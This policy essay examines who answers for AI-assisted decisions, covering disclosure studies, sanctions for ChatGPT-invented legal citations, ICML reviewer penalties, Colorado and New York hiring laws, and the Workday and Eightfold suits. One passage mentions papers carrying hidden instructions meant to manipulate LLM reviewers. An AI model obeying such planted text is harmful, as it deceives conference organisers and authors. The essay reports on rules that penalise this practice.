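To settle whether disclosure improves decisions, researchers would have to compare similar decisions made with and without a duty to disclose. In each set, they would count the errors and successful challenges and measure the differences between groups.

Researchers could use new laws to study the effects of disclosure. Ontario's rule applies only to employers with at least 25 employees, so researchers could compare hiring at companies just above and just below that size. Colorado's requirements begin in January 2027 and also cover lending, so researchers could compare lenders there with lenders in a similar state, before and after that date. Both studies would need records from all the companies, not only those that choose to publish them.

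Such comparisons would measure everything the duty changes, including any decision to drop AI. To measure the effect of the information alone, researchers must keep the tool the same and vary only what people know about it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) did this in a field experiment with 450 freelancers, who were hired for a task with AI recommendations. The experiment randomly varied whether the person evaluating them for further work could see how often they had followed the AI.

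Errors are the hardest part to measure, because a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. An independent panel could review a random sample of cases and decide them again, without knowing which applicants had received a disclosure. If 5% of refusals were wrong and disclosure reduced that to 4%, researchers would need about 6,700 refusals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

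Studies of disclosure rules would also have to follow cases beyond the first decision. If a lender made the same number of mistakes with and without disclosure, but more borrowers challenged them with disclosure, a study that stopped at the first decision would miss that effect.

| | Without disclosure | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 500 | 500 |
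| Challenges | 100 | 400 |
| Successful challenges | 20 | 120 |
| Wrong refusals that remain | 480 | 380 |

Disclosure led the lender to correct 100 more mistakes, but a study that looked only at the lender's first decisions would show no effect. Disclosure also led to 200 more failed challenges, which took up the lender's and the borrowers' time. Researchers would need to check who brought the successful challenges. If most came from borrowers with more education or better legal help, disclosure could reduce total errors while widening the gap between groups.

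## Who answers for the decision

Disclosure rules often shift responsibility for a mistake to the company that made the tool, the institution that uses it, the employee or reviewer who works with it, or the person being judged. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should fall on whoever can prevent harm most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to prevent it. If responsibility instead falls on someone who can't check the tool, mistakes will be as common as before.

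### The person who signs

ICLR's 2026 rules made people responsible for whatever an LLM produced for them, so the organisers could reject a reviewer's own submissions over invented references without working out whether the reviewer or the LLM had made the mistake. This seems fair, because a reviewer can look up a reference in a minute or two. A reviewer who adopts an LLM's view that a paper lacks novelty is also responsible for that view, but the rule is less effective here because the organisers can rarely prove such an opinion wrong.

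Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure places a similar responsibility on anyone who signs a filing in a US federal court. By signing, they certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law and facts behind it. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel applied this rule to the two New York lawyers whose invented citations led to the first standing orders on AI. Steven Schwartz had done the research with ChatGPT but was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief. LoDuca had not used ChatGPT or read any of the cited cases. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, partly because the lawyers had stood by the cases after the court questioned them.

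Rule 11 normally makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations. This is sensible because a firm can set up a routine check of every citation, which a junior lawyer working to a deadline might otherwise skip.

In *Zhang v. Chen* (2024), a family case in British Columbia, Canada, the lawyer Chong Ke cited two cases that ChatGPT had invented. Ke represented a father who wanted his children to visit him in China. Justice David Masuhara refused to order special costs, a severe penalty, because Ke had not meant to deceive the court and had withdrawn the cases before the hearing. But he made Ke pay personally for the extra work the false citations caused the other side. He also ordered Ke to check all other files Ke had before the court for AI-generated citations and report any to the court and the opposing parties. This was a disclosure duty too, but it applied to one lawyer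 with a known problem, so anyone who received a report would have had good reason to read it.

Neither judge needed a special rule on AI to penalise the lawyers. The lawyers they penalised could easily have prevented the mistakes, since looking up 20 citations at three minutes each takes an hour. If the lawyer who files the brief doesn't spend that hour, the opposing lawyer and a law clerk may each have to. Lawyers have continued to file invented citations since these cases, so the threat of sanctions doesn't stop everyone, but nobody knows how many lawyers now check their citations because of it.

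### Co-authors who share the penalty

ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the organisers to reject every paper a reviewer has co-written for the conference if that reviewer breaks its LLM policy, whatever the papers' merit. They can also reject all of an author's papers if one contains a hidden instruction meant to manipulate LLMs, even if some of that paper's authors knew nothing about it. They keep a list of offenders, which they may share with other conferences and journals.

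In 2026, ICML rejected 497 papers because an author had broken its rules while serving as a reviewer. If each paper had five authors and only one was at fault, there were almost 2,000 cases of a co-author losing a paper because of someone else's breach.

In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues urge the leaders of research groups to be vigilant, because one abusive paper can get all their other submissions rejected. A leader with 12 submissions has more to lose than a student with one, and can do more to prevent abuse by training students and reading drafts. Shared penalties also discourage a group from leaving the reviewing to its most junior member and treating any punishment as that person's problem. ICML requires each paper to nominate a reviewer in return for the reviews it receives. If that reviewer submits a chatbot's output, the authors have arguably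 not provided a review in return.

However, co-authors can't supervise a review, because ICML's confidentiality rules stop the reviewer from showing them the manuscript. The penalty also depends on how many papers and co-authors the reviewer has, which is unrelated to the offence. The same breach might get one paper with no co-authors rejected, or eight papers with 30. And a co-author who discovers a breach has a strong reason to keep quiet, since reporting it could get their own paper rejected.

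The case for shared penalties is stronger when the abuse is in the paper itself. ICML requires all co-authors to have seen and approved the final version, and any of them can search the file for hidden text in a few minutes. For abuse in reviews, rejecting only the paper for which the reviewer was responsible would be fairer, because it would spare co-authors on the reviewer's other papers. The 2026 rejections may have been closer to this than the written rule was, because they applied only to reviewers who were reviewing on behalf of a submission. No one seems to have tested whether shared penalties prevent more misuse than individual ones.

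### Employers and the makers of their software

New York City's Local Law 144 binds employers, although the vendor usually built the tool and often holds the data an auditor needs. A vendor may commission the audit, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection still holds the employer responsible for making sure it happens. A large employer can cite that responsibility to demand a proper audit before it buys the tool, but a small one has little leverage over the vendor and no access to the model, so its main choice is whether to use the tool at all.

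Vendors can usually find a flaw for less than their customers would spend in total. Suppose a résumé scorer used by 1,000 employers has a flaw that the vendor could find for $200,000 and each employer could find for $20,000. If every employer investigated separately, they would spend $20 million.

Colorado's 2026 act lets courts hold both the software's developer and the company that used it responsible for discrimination. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the act drops the 2024 act's duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, along with a separate legal claim for it. The 2026 act instead adds a section on liability for suits under the state's existing discrimination laws. Courts must divide fault between the developer and the company according to how much each was to blame.

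Suppose a rejected applicant wins $100,000, and the court finds the vendor 60% at fault for a biased score and the employer 40% at fault for rejecting low scorers without opening their applications. The vendor would owe $60,000 and the employer $40,000. If the vendor were bankrupt, the applicant might not be able to collect the vendor's $60,000 from the employer, because the act creates no joint liability beyond what existing law allows.

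The vendor is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. It therefore has a reason to warn employers in its manual against rejecting anyone on the score alone. An employer that ignores the warning may have to bear the whole loss. But any one of those conditions is enough to make the vendor liable, so the warning may not protect a vendor that advertised automatic rejection.

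The act also limits how far companies can shift liability by contract. A clause is void if it makes the employer pay for the vendor's own discrimination, or the vendor pay for the employer's. The act makes an exception for a vendor that gave the employer the required documentation, if the employer then used the software in a way the vendor had not provided for. Either company can still buy insurance.

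Using the software is not a defence to a discrimination claim, and neither is complying with the act's disclosure duties. Since October, Connecticut has barred employers from citing their use of AI as a defence to such claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

Colorado's disclosure duties may still make a discrimination suit easier to bring. A rejected applicant can ask who developed the software, and both the developer and the company that used the software must keep compliance records for at least three years. But only the attorney general can act on a missing notice. Levi and Ghaemmaghami, in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, put the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation.

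### The suits against Workday and Eightfold

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether existing law makes vendors liable. In 2023 the job seeker Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. A federal court in California first held that Mobley had not shown that Workday was an employment agency. The law firm Proskauer reports that in July 2024 the court let the suit proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting or advancing candidates.

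The court was worried about a gap in the law. Before that ruling, according to Epstein Becker Green, it had asked whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly provided software that screened out everyone who had attended a historically black college. An employer that didn't know about the filter could deny intending to discriminate, and the vendor could say it wasn't the one hiring.

In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers' liability. Under California law, a company that screens applicants for an employer can be directly liable for its own conduct.

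These rulings concern who can be sued and for what, and the court has not found that Workday's software discriminated. In May 2025 it provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have joined. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and refuse the plaintiffs' request for larger class actions, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

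Workday argues that it "made none of the decisions they challenge" and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined the suit. It also says that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This comparison is weak evidence that the software was fair, because people join such a suit after being rejected or ignored. It does show that applicants can't tell from a rejection whether software was involved.

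The lack of evidence about who was scored is a bigger problem for the plaintiffs, and better disclosure would have reduced it. If employers had told applicants about the software when they applied, they would at least know which of their applications it might have affected. Even a notice they ignored at the time could have become useful years later.

The suit against Eightfold over its applicant scores is now in federal court, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the company's April motion to dismiss. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) lists public professional information and proprietary datasets among the platform's sources. If that list is right, it supports the plaintiffs' claim that Eightfold does more than supply software.

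But the plaintiffs have lost some official support. The technology site Built In reports that in 2025 the CFPB withdrew its 2024 guidance that the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers algorithmic scores used in hiring.

If courts treat the scores as consumer reports, Eightfold will have to let applicants see and dispute their files. Employers will need applicants' written permission to obtain a report and must give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. This division would make sense because the vendor can correct the data and the employer is already in contact with the applicant. A company that wilfully breaks the law can owe each person between $100 and $1,000 even without proof of harm, so the total could be large when software has scored millions of people.

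### When the applicant has been told

Disclosure can also move responsibility to the person judged. An employer that posted a notice can answer a complaint by saying that the applicant knew about the software and applied anyway. This is no defence to a discrimination claim, but it can help in other disputes, such as when an applicant accuses the employer of deceiving people about the software.

Some rules shift the burden more directly to the person affected. A US lender that refuses credit can comply by offering to give its reasons instead of stating them, so an applicant who doesn't ask in time may never learn why.

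Something similar could happen in court. Federal law lets the parties waive some objections to a judge's impartiality after the judge has disclosed the grounds on the record. If judges disclosed their AI use before ruling, an appeals court might decide that a party that said nothing had accepted it. That would be fair if the judge had shown the parties an AI summary of a witness's testimony and invited corrections, but not if the only disclosure was a standard sentence on the court's website.

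Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the general case against relying on such notices in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). They argue that disclosure works only if lawmakers require the right information, companies present it well, and recipients read it, understand it and use it to decide better. In their view, this rarely happens. Reading many notices also takes time. Someone who applies for 100 jobs and spends two minutes on each employer's AI notice will need more than three hours, and may learn only that there is no way to avoid the software.

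Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that lawmakers like disclosure because it costs the government little and looks like action, so it can displace rules that would do more. Colorado's rewritten act partly fits this description, but the state kept its ordinary discrimination laws and added a right to human review.

The usual reply is that regulators, journalists and courts can use published information even if the people it was written for ignore it. In New York City, few applicants have probably studied the bias audits, but the State Comptroller's staff examined companies that had published theirs and found potential violations that the city had missed. The Fifth Circuit relied on Judge Wingate's letter about a clerk's use of Perplexity, although it was addressed to a court administrator.

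That reply is convincing only for information these other readers can get. A journalist can compare public audits but can't see a lender's letter to an applicant. An investigator with access to a company's records could compare the letters, which is why record-keeping rules like Colorado's matter. A general notice on a careers page is the hardest disclosure to defend because it gives applicants almost nothing to act on and regulators little to check, yet the employer can still point to it when someone complains.

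### Whether the human in charge has any control

Institutions often answer worries about AI by promising that a person makes the final decision. Madeleine Clare Elish warns in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that this person may take the blame for a system they barely control. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can protect the technology and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. The pilots took much of the blame, although automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand in such conditions.

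In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people usually can't do the checking these policies require. A promise of human oversight can make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable and shift responsibility from the agency and the vendor to front-line staff. Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that its proposed oversight works.

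This argument applies only weakly to peer reviewers. A reviewer has the whole paper, decides whether to use a chatbot and can write the review without one. The ICML reviewers who broke their promise had that choice. Conferences share some responsibility if they assign too many papers or set short deadlines, but an overworked reviewer can still ask for more time or send a short, honest review.

Recruiters often have much less control. Suppose software ranks 300 résumés and a recruiter opens only the top 40. At three minutes each, reading all 300 would take 15 hours, and the employer may have allowed only two. The recruiter can fairly answer for the choice among those 40, but the employer should answer for the other 260 rejections because it chose the software and set the time limit.

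Colorado's definition of meaningful human review deals with part of this problem. The reviewer must know enough to understand the software's intended use, its important limitations and the main factors behind its output. A recruiter with that information could spot a score that rests on something irrelevant. But the act sets no minimum time for a review, so an employer can give a recruiter full authority to overrule the software but no time to do so.

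Loan officers' control over the decision varies more. They have none over applicants whom knockout rules reject at the start. For borderline applicants, the officer may have full authority to depart from the model's recommendation, but also a personal reason to follow it. If the officer approves a loan against the recommendation and the borrower defaults, the mistake is recorded under the officer's name, whereas nobody finds out if an applicant refused on the model's recommendation would have repaid.

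US law keeps the lender responsible for discrimination and for giving accurate reasons, even though the lender may blame the officer internally. To check whether its officers have real control, a lender could count how often they depart from the model's recommendations. If they overturn only two of every 1,000 refusals it recommends, either the model is very good or the officers are accepting whatever it suggests. The lender could find out which by having other officers decide a random sample of the same applications without seeing the model's recommendations.
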